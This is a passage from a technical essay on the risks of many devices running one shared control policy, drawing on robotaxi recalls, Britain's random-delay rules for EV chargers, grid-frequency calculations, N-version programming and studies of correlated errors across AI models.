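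Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Entries would tend to cluster like this if several cars met the same closure, because a layout that misleads one copy of the software will often mislead another. But the report does not give the exact locations or the number of cars that handled the same closures correctly. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the flaw appeared nearly every time or only occasionally.

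This recall comes closest to showing a flaw in a shared learned policy. According to the report, the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. Self-driving systems usually use trained models to recognize objects, so the first problem probably involved a learned component. The second could come from training or from a priority set by an engineer, and the report does not specify which. Either way, lost connections and slow human replies cannot explain why the cars entered the zone.

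### How quickly one fix reaches every car

A fleet with one policy also has an advantage over human drivers because a company can update every car, while a person who learns to recognize an unusual road closure cannot quickly pass that skill to thousands of others. Waymo took 13 days to update its fleet. It owned all the recalled cars, so it did not have to find their owners or wait for them to respond. Germany's repair of its solar inverters, by contrast, often required a visit from an electrician.

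Finding the right fix took longer than distributing it. Waymo finished the update 79 days after the first Phoenix entry and 42 days after the Bay Area entries. Its first measures, in April, did not prevent the May entries. A shared policy speeds up repair only once engineers understand the flaw, and if the trigger is rare, they may have few examples to study.

Until then, a company can restrict what the fleet does. Waymo's safety committee met to restrict freeway driving the day after the Bay Area entries, four weeks before the software update began. Waymo had responded similarly to an earlier flaw that could make cars slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall, every affected car had received tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April 2026, while the final remedy was still in development.

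Fixes sometimes reach the fleet before the public learns of the recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars could start moving again before a stopped school bus had turned off its warning lights. All the affected cars already had new software when the company filed the report.

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo announced a fleet-wide update within days. By 30 January it could mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the cars' requests for help, and it had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At a city hearing in March, Jain said that cars notified of an outage no longer need to contact an agent at each dark light (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

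This removes much of the load on the agents but makes the cars depend on a shared message. If the message fails to arrive, the old queue could return. If someone marks the wrong region, every car there could wrongly become less cautious. Software updates carry a similar risk, which a company can limit by updating the fleet in stages, though this leaves some cars unrepaired for longer.

A common policy does not guarantee a quick recovery. Baidu also controlled its fleet in Wuhan, but passengers there waited four months for even a partial return of service. Baidu had to satisfy regulators as well as engineers, and if the fault was in the servers, new driving software alone would not have fixed it.

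### From city streets to the power grid

Stopped cars do their damage where they stand. The hundred cars in Wuhan had no effect on traffic in Beijing, but a single car in San Francisco was enough to delay an ambulance. A charger works almost the other way round. One that switches on at the wrong moment is harmless, but it adds to every other charger on the same synchronized grid, even one hundreds of kilometres away. No national operator would notice a hundred of them. (Overloaded transformers are closer to traffic jams, because they depend on which devices share a street.)

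A flaw in a robotaxi policy can therefore attract attention while the fleet is still small, whereas a similar flaw in a charger may have no visible effect on the grid until hundreds of thousands of homes have that charger. Waymo's cars also had to drive to the trigger, a construction zone, one by one, but a price or a change in grid frequency reaches every charger at almost the same time, so the recall's ratio of one entry for every 300 cars would be a poor guide to the share of chargers that might fail together.

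The overload in San Francisco carries over more directly to chargers. They request instructions from servers rather than from people, but servers can also get more requests than they can handle. If a million chargers reconnect after a regional outage, they can overwhelm a server that easily handles their usual traffic. Their default behavior while they wait then matters as much as it did for the cars, since a stopped robotaxi still takes up road space. Charging adds demand and stopping removes it, so either default can disturb the grid if enough chargers follow it at the same time.

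Grid operators would also have much less time to intervene than Waymo did. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and its staff could still move cars one at a time that evening. A large enough surge in electricity demand could trigger automatic disconnections within seconds. The first such event would be over before anyone had diagnosed it, so a software update could only prevent later ones.

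## How far does randomization help?

Making each charger wait a random time before it starts is the simplest way to keep a million of them from starting in the same second. Britain already requires this of new private car chargers. The delay makes demand rise gradually instead of all at once, but demand still reaches the same level, and devices that serve as emergency reserve cannot wait. Other methods choose at random which devices respond, or give each device its own trigger. Engineers designed all of these as hand-written rules, but a random delay would work equally well with a learned control policy because it begins after the policy has chosen an action.

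### Britain's ten-minute rule

Regulation 11 of the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* makes a charger draw a new random delay, to the nearest second, whenever it is about to start charging or change its power. The delay lasts up to 600 seconds by default. The charger must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the limit to be changed remotely. Because the rule covers decreases in power as well as increases, it also staggers when chargers stop at the end of a cheap night rate.

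Under the rules, the delay does not apply if the user overrides it, if the charging schedule already includes an equivalent random delay, or if the charger is providing response services, a form of demand response. ev.energy, the aggregator in the British charging trial, adds the delays from its own platform so that charger makers don't have to program them. But a fault in the platform could remove the delay from every charger it serves.

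The government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would replace the 2021 regulations and extend the delay to smart home batteries, heat pumps, storage heaters and some hot water cylinders, with the same limits of 10 and 30 minutes. According to the consultation document published with the draft, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), some companies had read the user's right to override the delay as permission to switch it off for good. The draft would close this loophole by making each override last for one charging session.

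The government first planned to put these rules before Parliament in the first half of 2026. By July it expected to do so later in the year, according to Payaca, a company that sells software to installers. In August, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) still gave 31 December 2027 as the date from which new heating appliances and batteries would have to comply.

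The consultation document also recommends how devices should behave after a power cut, when they might otherwise all restart together. A device without an aggregator should wait a random time before resuming. One with an aggregator should cancel its old schedule, randomize any load that continues, and wait for new instructions. If only the internet connection fails, the device should carry on as before, which rules out switching suddenly to a default such as "charge now". These recommendations are voluntary, but the government intends to make them binding from 2029.

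### The same seven gigawatts, more slowly

Suppose a million 7 kW chargers all start charging at midnight because the price drops. The table compares what happens with no delay and under each of the two British limits, on a 50 Hz grid that stores 120 GW·s and has no reserve.

| | No delay | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in demand | 7 GW at once | 700 MW per minute | 233 MW per minute |
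| Time until frequency falls to 49.5 Hz | 0.3 seconds | 20 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Time until relays start to cut off customers (48.8 Hz) | 0.8 seconds | 31 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Final demand from the chargers | 7 GW | 7 GW | 7 GW |

The times for the ramps come from the earlier formula for frequency, applied to an imbalance that grows by r gigawatts every second:

fall in frequency after t seconds = f₀rt² / (4E)

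A real grid has reserve, and the delay gives it time to respond. Batteries can respond well within 20 seconds but not reliably within a third of a second. But if the operator holds only enough reserve to cover Britain's largest planned loss, 1.8 GW, the ten-minute ramp uses it up in 2.6 minutes and the thirty-minute ramp in 7.7. The remaining 5.2 GW has to come from power stations that the operator has already told to stand by. The operator can arrange that for a nightly tariff change, but much less easily for a price sent by mistake.

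The delay does not lower the peak because each car charges for much longer than the delay lasts. If the delays are spread evenly between zero and T, and each car charges for a time d, then

peak demand = N × P × (d / T), or N × P if d is longer than T

where N is the number of chargers and P is the power of each. A 7 kW charger takes 77 minutes to replace the 9 kWh of the typical commute in the German simulation. To halve the peak, the delay would have to range up to 154 minutes. To bring it below 2 GW, it would have to range up to four and a half hours, most of the night. The same reasoning applies to the 10,000 air conditioners that restart after a long power cut. Each runs for at least half an hour, so a ten-minute delay would leave their peak at 56 MW.

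A ten-minute limit therefore protects the national grid's frequency but does almost nothing for a neighborhood transformer, which overheats when it carries too much power for too long. The limit would hardly have changed the 1 a.m. peak in the British trial.

Chance makes the ramp only slightly uneven. With a ten-minute limit, an average of 1,667 chargers start each second, and the number typically varies by only about 41. This holds only if the chargers draw their delays independently. Software usually produces "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a given value, the seed. If a million copies of the same program used the time of day as their seed, they would draw the same delay and start together. Regulation 11 requires a random delay but does not explicitly require it to be independent of other chargers' delays. Including the charger's serial number in the seed would avoid the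 problem.

### What network companies doubt

Britain's network companies expect to need more than the ten-minute delay as charging demand grows. The Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?*, a short brief inviting ideas from innovators, says the new solution must smooth demand without making life harder for drivers. It also warns of "a new problem if several consumers override simultaneously". A cold evening or a storm warning could give thousands of drivers a reason to override the delay at once. The brief does not estimate when the delay will stop being enough.

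One alternative in the brief is Australia's "dynamic operating envelope", which limits a plugged-in car to the network's spare capacity. Unlike a short delay, this limit can lower the peak. The brief also suggests aligning the delay with half-hourly prices. With a delay of up to 30 minutes, the ramp that starts at one price change would end at the next, so demand would change gradually instead of in steps.

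However, the manufacturers' trade association, BEAMA, has asked the government to minimize the random delays. The average wait under the present default is five minutes, which makes no difference to a driver on most nights, but a wait of several hours could leave some cars short of charge in the morning. More drivers are also likely to override a longer delay.

### Commands that skip the delay

Response services are exempt from the random delay for good reason. If a power station failed and a million chargers drawing 7 GW received a command to stop, a random delay of up to ten minutes would mean that only 0.5 percent of them had stopped after three seconds. Demand would have fallen by 35 MW by the time the frequency might be reaching the relay threshold.

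The exemption also leaves direct commands to a whole fleet, the most powerful common signal, with no protection against synchronization. A large enough aggregator could switch as much power in a second as the largest loss that Britain's grid operator plans for. This is useful at the right moment, but the same command sent by mistake, or the release of all the chargers at once when the emergency ends, would cause the surge that the delay is meant to prevent.

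The draft rules would apparently widen this gap. They exempt any flexibility service that a "load controller" directly controls. A load controller is anyone, other than the user, who creates, changes or times the signals that adjust an appliance's power. Under this definition, the exemption could cover an aggregator's ordinary nightly charging schedule as well as an emergency command. The government plans to address this with licences that would require load controllers to manage delays without endangering the grid.

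However, the new rules for chargers would take effect six months after the government makes them, while under the department's August response, load controllers would not need a licence until March 2028. The department also intends to exempt companies that control devices only for the customer's benefit without providing services to grid operators or wholesale traders, though it was still taking comments on the wording. Depending on the final text, a company that schedules thousands of chargers purely to lower bills might need neither a random delay nor a licence.

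### Leaving it to chance which devices respond

When a grid operator needs only a small cut in demand, switching off a whole fleet would cut too much, even if it happened slowly. In randomized switching, the operator broadcasts a probability, and each device draws a random number to decide whether to act.

Suppose 250,000 water heaters draw 4 kW each when they run, and 40 percent of them are running, for a total of 400 MW. To reduce this to 300 MW, the operator broadcasts a signal that makes each running heater switch off with probability 0.25. About 25,000 switch off, and demand falls by 100 MW, give or take about half a megawatt.

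If x is the share of heaters running, and the signal sets the probability of switching off and on at each step, then on average

next x = x × (1 − probability off) + (1 − x) × probability on

x must stay at 0.3 to hold demand at 300 MW. It does so if, at every step, each heater that is on switches off with probability 0.07 and each heater that is off switches on with probability 0.03, because 2.1 percent of the fleet then switches each way. Total demand stays level while the heaters take turns, so no family has to wait for the whole event, and the constant switching keeps the fleet scattered.

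This is a simple case of mean-field control, which Meyn and other researchers have applied to electricity demand. The outcome of the random draws would be hard to predict for a few devices, but with hundreds of thousands, the share in each state follows an equation almost exactly, so an engineer can design the signal for the whole fleet without tracking any single heater. Mehta and Meyn call the result virtual energy storage, because the operator can raise and lower demand much as it would charge and discharge a battery. They consider it crucial that each device receives some information about the whole system, both for accuracy and to reduce the chance of synchronization.

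Each heater still has to keep its water warm, so it must switch on at its lower temperature limit regardless of the signal. If the operator holds demand down for too long, more and more heaters reach that limit. Random switching can spread out the rebound in demand that follows, but cannot remove it. Simulations by Granitsas and colleagues and by Nazir and Hiskens showed that random switching does not always prevent swings or synchronization either.

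### How much randomness is enough

Computer networks had a similar problem before smart appliances existed. In the early 1990s, Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson studied routers, the machines that pass data from one network to another. Each router periodically sent its neighbors an update about the routes it knew. The routers could end up sending their updates at the same time, even though nobody had programmed them to.

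The cause was a small delay in restarting each router's timer. A router restarted its timer only after it had sent its own update and processed any that had arrived in the meantime. If two routers sent updates at nearly the same time, each had to process the other's, so they restarted their timers together and stayed synchronized. A larger group had more updates to process, which made its cycle slightly longer than a lone router's. The group therefore sent its updates a little later each cycle relative to lone routers, until they coincided with another router's update and that router joined the group.

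Floyd and Jacobson found that adding a single router could turn a network with scattered updates into one with fully synchronized updates. A small random variation in the timers did not help, because a router could leave a group only if its timer went off well before the others had finished their work. As a rule of thumb, the random part of the timer had to be at least ten times as long as the time needed to process one message. They also suggested a larger variation, with each wait drawn at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal interval.

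The mathematical model that Mehta and Meyn use to introduce their survey has a similar threshold. In the Kuramoto model, each device is a point moving around a circle, like the thermostats described earlier:

speed of device i = its natural speed + κ × average of sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) + random noise

Here θᵢ is the position of device i, and the average runs over the positions θⱼ of all the devices. The coupling κ sets how strongly each device is pulled towards the rest. The devices synchronize only when κ exceeds a critical value. For identical devices, this value is σ², where σ is the strength of the noise, so doubling the noise quadruples the coupling needed to synchronize the fleet.

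Neither result gives the right amount of randomness for chargers or heaters, whose coupling depends on the grid and the market. As in those results, though, the right amount depends on how strongly the devices influence one another. A random delay that works for a small fleet can fail once the fleet is large enough to move the electricity price or the grid frequency.

### Staggered thresholds instead of random waits

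Randomization can slow the response to an emergency. Kasis and Lestas (2020), in *Frequency Regulation with Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, describe an early design that shifted each appliance's temperature limits as the grid frequency changed. It performed well in simulation, but later work showed that it could synchronize the appliances, so researchers made each one switch at a random time. Kasis and Lestas object that these random waits limit how quickly a fleet can help when the frequency drops suddenly.

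The size of the loss depends on the average wait. If the average is ten seconds and each device is equally likely to act at any moment, only 26 percent will have acted after three seconds. Cutting the average to one second raises that to 95 percent, but the fleet then switches almost all at once. Each device could instead decide at random, once, whether to act immediately, as in the water heater example. But the operator would then need to broadcast the right probability at the first attempt, before it had properly measured the shortage.

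Kasis and Lestas propose a rule that gives each refrigerator or air conditioner its own frequency threshold instead of a random wait. A device switches off as soon as the frequency falls by more than its threshold, and on as soon as the frequency rises by more than that, unless its temperature is too close to the limit that would make it switch back. Otherwise, it behaves like an ordinary thermostat, and its temperature always stays within the normal band. A small disturbance switches only the most sensitive devices, and a larger one switches more. German engineers used the same idea when they gave new solar inverters a range of disconnection thresholds.

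The thresholds must be far enough apart that the devices cannot keep triggering themselves. For every possible frequency deviation w, the design must satisfy

sum of ζd over all loads with thresholds up to w ≤ (w − δ) / L

The power of a load is d, and ζ is the share of time it normally spends on or off, whichever is larger. Their product is the most by which the load's demand can differ from its average. L is the largest frequency deviation that a changing disturbance of up to 1 GW could cause, and δ is a small margin. (If w is smaller than δ, no load may have a threshold that low.)

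Suppose L is 0.5 Hz per GW, the refrigerators run 30 percent of the time, and the margin is negligible. Then ζ is 0.7, and at most about 290 MW of refrigerators can have thresholds within 0.1 Hz of normal. A 1 GW fleet would need thresholds that extend to at least 0.35 Hz from normal. If the whole fleet shared a threshold of 0.1 Hz, it would be about three and a half times the 290 MW limit.

Under this condition, the loads that respond to a deviation of w cannot cause another that large, even if they all switch at the worst possible times. The next deviation is smaller, so it reaches fewer thresholds, and this repeats until no load is responding to frequency.

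#### What the proof guarantees

Kasis and Lestas prove that as the number of loads grows towards infinity, with their total power fixed, there will be arbitrarily long periods in which the frequency stays arbitrarily close to normal. The proof does not give a time by which such a period must begin, or show that the frequency stays close to normal forever. It assumes that the grid has a single frequency and stable generators that can restore that frequency to normal, that all the loads have the same power, and that the temperature around each one is constant.

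Another assumption, that the ratio between any two devices' cycle lengths is irrational, matters more for policy monoculture. It rules out two devices with exactly the same cycle. Kasis and Lestas point out that an exact match is unlikely in practice, but devices with nearly equal cycles drift apart very slowly. Identical refrigerators in similar kitchens could therefore satisfy the assumption and still stay bunched for a long time. The proof relies on natural differences in cycle length to scatter the devices once the thresholds have stopped them from reacting to one another.

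Kasis and Lestas tested the rule in a detailed simulation of the northeastern North American grid, with 28.55 GW of demand. The simulation included 10,000 refrigerators with a combined power of 2.5 GW, each representing about a hundred real ones. When demand suddenly rose by 1 GW, the largest frequency deviation was smaller with staggered thresholds than with ordinary thermostats or a randomized scheme at either of two strengths. The refrigerators did not synchronize. The stronger randomized scheme did better than the weaker one but can make appliances switch more often. Because the test covered only two settings of one randomized scheme, it does not show that staggered thresholds would beat every randomized design. Kasis and Lestas suggest combining the two approaches.

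Their rule still involves some chance. In the simulation, they drew the thresholds at random, between 0.01 and 0.26 Hz, and then checked that the result met the condition with a 20 percent margin. A manufacturer could do the same in the factory, so that devices would not have to draw random numbers in an emergency. The burden would be uneven, since a refrigerator with a threshold of 0.01 Hz would respond to tiny disturbances all day, while one at 0.26 Hz would hardly ever act.

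Somebody would also have to assign the thresholds across the whole market, because the condition limits the sum over all loads on the grid. Ten makers that each satisfy it separately could violate it together. L is likely to grow as grids retire spinning machines, so thresholds that are far enough apart today might be too close in ten years.

### Paying aggregators to spread demand

If the problem is the peak itself, charging has to move to another hour. Samende and colleagues propose that the local network operator pay aggregators to move it. The operator would regularly assign each aggregator a capacity based on its past demand and the current state of the network. The aggregator would aim to keep its total demand between 40 and 70 percent of that capacity, the "ideal" zone. Demand above 100 percent would count as a critical overload.

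The aggregator earns a fixed fee for every kilowatt-hour of demand below its capacity and a variable reward for spreading its demand more evenly. It can lose part of its payment if its demand exceeds the capacity, though the operator may waive this penalty when the network is not congested.

Suppose an aggregator controls 30 cars on one street and receives a capacity of 200 kW. If all the cars charge together at 7 kW, they draw 210 kW, which is an overload. If 15 charge first and then the other 15, they draw 105 kW at a time, in the middle of the ideal zone. At 77 minutes per car, both groups finish in about two and a half hours, well within a six-hour cheap period. The owners lose nothing if the price is flat all night. If one hour is cheapest, some owners pay slightly more, and the payment would have to cover the difference.

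Unlike a tariff, the capacity can differ from street to street, so it would not send the same signal to the whole country. But if the operator measures improvement against an aggregator's own past demand, a company whose cars used to bunch has more to gain than one that always spread them out.

Nobody has yet shown how well the payment works. The paper gives only the design and leaves real-time use to future work, although its abstract says it demonstrates a real-life implementation. The Alberta app that made cars take turns lowered their peak, but it controlled the cars directly, so it does not show whether a payment would persuade an aggregator to do the same.

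### When every device makes the same mistake

Random timing changes when devices act, but not what they decide to do. In the example of cars choosing between 2 a.m. and 3 a.m., a random draw helped because either hour was acceptable and the only problem was too many cars in one of them. If a failed server sends a price of zero during a shortage, and every copy of a charging policy responds by charging, randomizing the start times does not solve the problem because charging at any time during the shortage makes it worse.

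Random delays can still give someone time to intervene. If the operator of the charging service notices the error and cancels the command after three minutes, delays spread over ten minutes will have let 30 percent of a million chargers start, drawing 2.1 GW. Delays spread over thirty minutes will have let only 10 percent start, drawing 0.7 GW. This works only if people or monitoring software recognize the mistake that quickly and can still reach the chargers. Without a correction, all the chargers eventually start and draw 7 GW. Likewise, if the robotaxis in Wuhan had each waited a random few minutes before stopping, they would have blocked the same roads a little later.

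## Does it help to run different policies?

If every charger in a country runs the same control policy, a single flaw can affect them all. The fleet can instead be divided among several policies, so that a flaw in one affects only the chargers that run it. This makes total failure much rarer but partial failures more common. It is worthwhile only if the grid can survive losing all the chargers on one policy and the policies fail at different times.

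### Rare large failures or frequent small ones

Suppose a policy mishandles 1 percent of regional voltage dips by switching on every charger that runs it. With one policy, the whole fleet fails in 1 percent of dips. Now suppose four policies each run a quarter of the fleet, each mishandles 1 percent of dips, and they fail independently. Then

chance that all four fail = 0.01⁴ = 1 in 100 million

chance that at least one fails = 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9 percent

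Splitting the fleet between different policies changes how many chargers fail together. The average number of failures stays the same, because each charger still fails in 1 percent of dips.

| Number of policies | At least one fails | At least two fail | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.06% | 1 in 100 million |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.27% | practically never |

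A million chargers at 7 kW can draw 7 GW, so each quarter of the fleet draws up to 1.75 GW, just below the 1.8 GW loss that Britain plans for. If the full reserve is available, the grid can absorb the failure of one quarter, but not of two or more in the same dip. That happens in about one dip in 1,700, whereas a single policy would fail across the whole fleet in one dip in 100.

With two million chargers, each quarter of the fleet accounts for 3.5 GW, so the surge from any one policy failing exceeds the reserve. Running four policies then makes exceeding the reserve almost four times as likely as running one. Eight policies would bring each share back to 1.75 GW and the risk down to 0.27 percent, so the number of policies has to grow with the fleet. Four policies might still be better than one if the operator cares about the size of the surge, because 3.5 GW would probably force relays to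 cut off fewer districts than 14 GW.

The policies also have to vary within each local area. If a developer fits the same charger in every home on a street, those chargers will all run the same policy, even if many different policies are in use across the country.

All these figures are very sensitive to the assumption that the policies fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each policy's failures come from a cause that affects all four at once, such as a fault in a software component that every maker buys from the same supplier. The whole fleet then fails in at least 1 in 1,000 dips, which is only ten times better than a single policy and 100,000 times worse than if failures were independent.

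### Do separately built programs fail separately?

Engineers of safety-critical software have relied on the same assumption. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and a machine runs them all and takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference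 program that had already been tested on several million.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program failed 323 times, and a particular program from the other university also failed each of those times.

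About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. They also suggest that testing may catch unique faults more easily than common ones. If so, most of the flaws left in several well-tested charging policies could be shared.

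The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that the method never works. Some of the method's proponents attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. None of the programs was learned. A learned policy's flaws are more likely to come from its training data or simulator than from a misunderstanding of geometry, so the tenfold excess is not an estimate for chargers.

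#### Shared errors in learned models

Language models provide more recent evidence about learned systems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60 percent across 71 models, as mentioned earlier. Across another 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

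Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more of the same errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Buying from several makers may therefore provide less diversity as their products improve.

That measure does not apply directly to chargers. A simple charger can only charge or wait at any moment, so two policies that are both wrong must be doing the same thing. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong at once. Language models also learn from heavily overlapping text, while two charger makers may have quite different data.

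The chance that two policies fail together depends on their failure rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

One study paired 15 language models and used their internal activity to judge whether each accepted a false statement as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false statement 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

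Diversity helped so little partly because these models often made mistakes, and about half of their joint errors would have happened by coincidence. Correlation matters much more for reliable devices. If two policies each fail 1 percent of the time, they would both fail by coincidence 0.01 percent of the time, and a correlation of 0.26 adds another 0.26 percentage points. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then prevent about a quarter of the joint failures, but they would still be 27 times as common as if the policies failed independently.

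It is also very hard to prove that reliable policies fail independently. If no joint failure occurs in n random tests, we can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate of one in 100 million for four policies would take about 300 million voltage dips without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

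### 256 agents on one base model

In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) estimate how much a shared model could cost a company that runs many AI agents. They simulate customer-service agents that sometimes cause financial losses and calculate how much money the company would need per agent to cover recoverable losses at the 99 percent level.

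| Fleet | Money needed per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on one base model | $782 |

In their simulation, agent i enters a dangerous state when

√r F + √(1 − r) εᵢ

falls below a threshold. F is a random condition that the whole fleet shares, such as an attack that works on the base model, and εᵢ is random and specific to the agent. The researchers set r at 0.55 and chose the threshold so that each agent enters the dangerous state 3 percent of the time. In a large fleet, the εᵢ terms average out but F does not, so the money needed per agent stops falling well above the average loss of $59.

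The shared fleet needs about five times as much per agent as the independent one, but only about a third as much as a single agent, because part of the risk is still individual. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameters illustrative, and they assumed the correlation instead of measuring it, so their calculation shows how sharing a policy could raise the risk, but not by how much in any real fleet. The measure also suits a bank better than a grid, because financial losses add up dollar by dollar, whereas simultaneous switching may do little harm until it exceeds the reserve.

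Nagaraj and Lee also show how agents on different models could still act together. If each agent adopts a fraction λ of the others' average behavior, the fleet's average harm grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 on a calm day to 0.6 in a crisis, that factor doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. They call the rise in λ under stress an untested conjecture.

Chargers and batteries rarely copy each other, but they respond to each other through prices and grid frequency. Running different policies would therefore not by itself prevent the oscillations described earlier.

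### Two charging algorithms on one transformer

Mixing policies can also change how well each of them works. In *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles*, Rate, Le Guern and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 cars that learned when to charge at a shared transformer. The cars arrived around 9 a.m. and stayed for seven to ten hours. Electricity was cheapest when solar panels produced most. If too many cars tried to charge at once, the simulation disconnected some at random, and those cars had to charge at another time.

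Ten cars used Linear Thompson Sampling (LinTS). This method makes a simple estimate of each quarter-hour's likely reward from the forecast price, the time and the week, adds some randomness, and then picks the best quarter-hours. The other ten used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a neural network in small steps. Every car learned separately, so even cars with the same algorithm did not share a trained policy.

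When the transformer could charge 14 cars at once, the LinTS cars quickly found good schedules and kept them. When it could charge only six, they again improved quickly, but their results then got worse as the PPO cars learned better compromises between low prices and crowding around the hours that the LinTS cars favored. LinTS assumes that its surroundings follow a stable pattern, so it adapted poorly to competitors that were still learning.

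The shortage arose because the cars competed for the cheapest part of the day. Total capacity was sufficient, since a car needed about 1.7 hours of charging on average, and six chargers could have served all 20 cars in just under six hours.

The PPO cars took about 500 simulated days to overtake the others. In a real neighborhood, prices and car ownership would change in that time, and a company that sells fixed policies might never see the same effect. The simulation was small, and the published comparison covers each group's rewards and missed charging targets, not the peak load on a real network. The result is still a useful warning that a policy that tests well in a fleet of its own kind may do worse when a competitor's policy arrives, even if the original policy hasn't changed.

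### Which arguments about hiring apply to devices?

Most of the theory of algorithmic monoculture concerns decisions about people, especially hiring. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate shared one. The private algorithms make independent errors.

The shared algorithm can be the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does, yet lead to worse hires overall when both use it. The second firm then takes the next candidate on the same flawed list, whereas using its own algorithm would add new information about the candidates. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the gap in this model is modest and appears only under particular conditions.

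Chargers that all run when the price is lowest create a similar conflict between each owner and the grid. The loss in hiring comes from missing information about candidates, but a million charging policies can overload the network even with perfect information about the price.

Hedden and Raghavan reject the common objection that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Their argument relies on the number of jobs to limit how many people every firm can reject. It does not apply to devices, because nothing similar limits how many chargers can switch on in the same second.

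Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had selected at random. Part of the difference may reflect real agreement about who suited the job rather than shared error. Nominally separate decisions by 20 devices may also be far from independent.

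Economic results about monoculture are also hard to apply here. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare" in the markets it models. Hedden and Raghavan describe a related result in which firms choosing freely achieve at least half of the best possible welfare. In their view, competition helps because a firm can gain by finding information that others lack. A charger maker may have no such incentive if everyone connected to the grid shares the harm from a synchronized surge.

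#### Voting and experimenting

A stronger objection to monoculture is that it wastes information. Hedden and Raghavan's answer is to combine several algorithms into one. In their hiring simulations, firms that all used the average of many independent estimates did slightly better than firms that each used their own estimate, and clearly better than firms that all shared a single estimate.

Each charger could run three policies and follow the majority. If each policy fails independently in 1 percent of dips, the majority fails in only 0.03 percent. If the fleet were instead split into thirds, each running one policy, at least one third would fail in 3 percent of dips. Voting therefore prevents the failures that would affect only one third of the fleet, but when the majority fails, the whole fleet fails. Voting helps less if the policies' errors are correlated.

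Voting would not reduce a surge caused by every policy correctly following the same price. It could make the surge worse, because devices that used to disagree about the best minute would now all follow the majority. In this case, adding a random delay would help more than making decisions more accurate.

Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection. In another simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options with unknown rewards, always taking the one that had looked better so far. When they all shared their results, a run of bad luck could turn everyone away from the better option. Separate groups identified the better option more often. Devices could in principle have the same problem, since a company that runs one charging policy everywhere learns little about the alternatives. But the company could learn much of the same by trying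 new policies on a small part of its fleet.

### Different models from the same data

A company could try to create diversity cheaply by training its policy ten times, but whether this works depends on why the policy fails. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish failures caused by missing data from failures caused by random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights.

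If a rare kind of event is missing from the data, training again on the same records usually cannot teach a model how to handle it. Suppose one in every 1,000 voltage dips has an unusual shape. A collection of 1,000 random recordings has a 37 percent chance of containing none:

chance of missing the unusual dip = (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

Ten policies trained on that collection would all share the gap. The company would need about 4,600 recordings to reduce the chance of a gap to 1 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that such cases require more data, and warn that extra models give "false security" unless independent data supports them.

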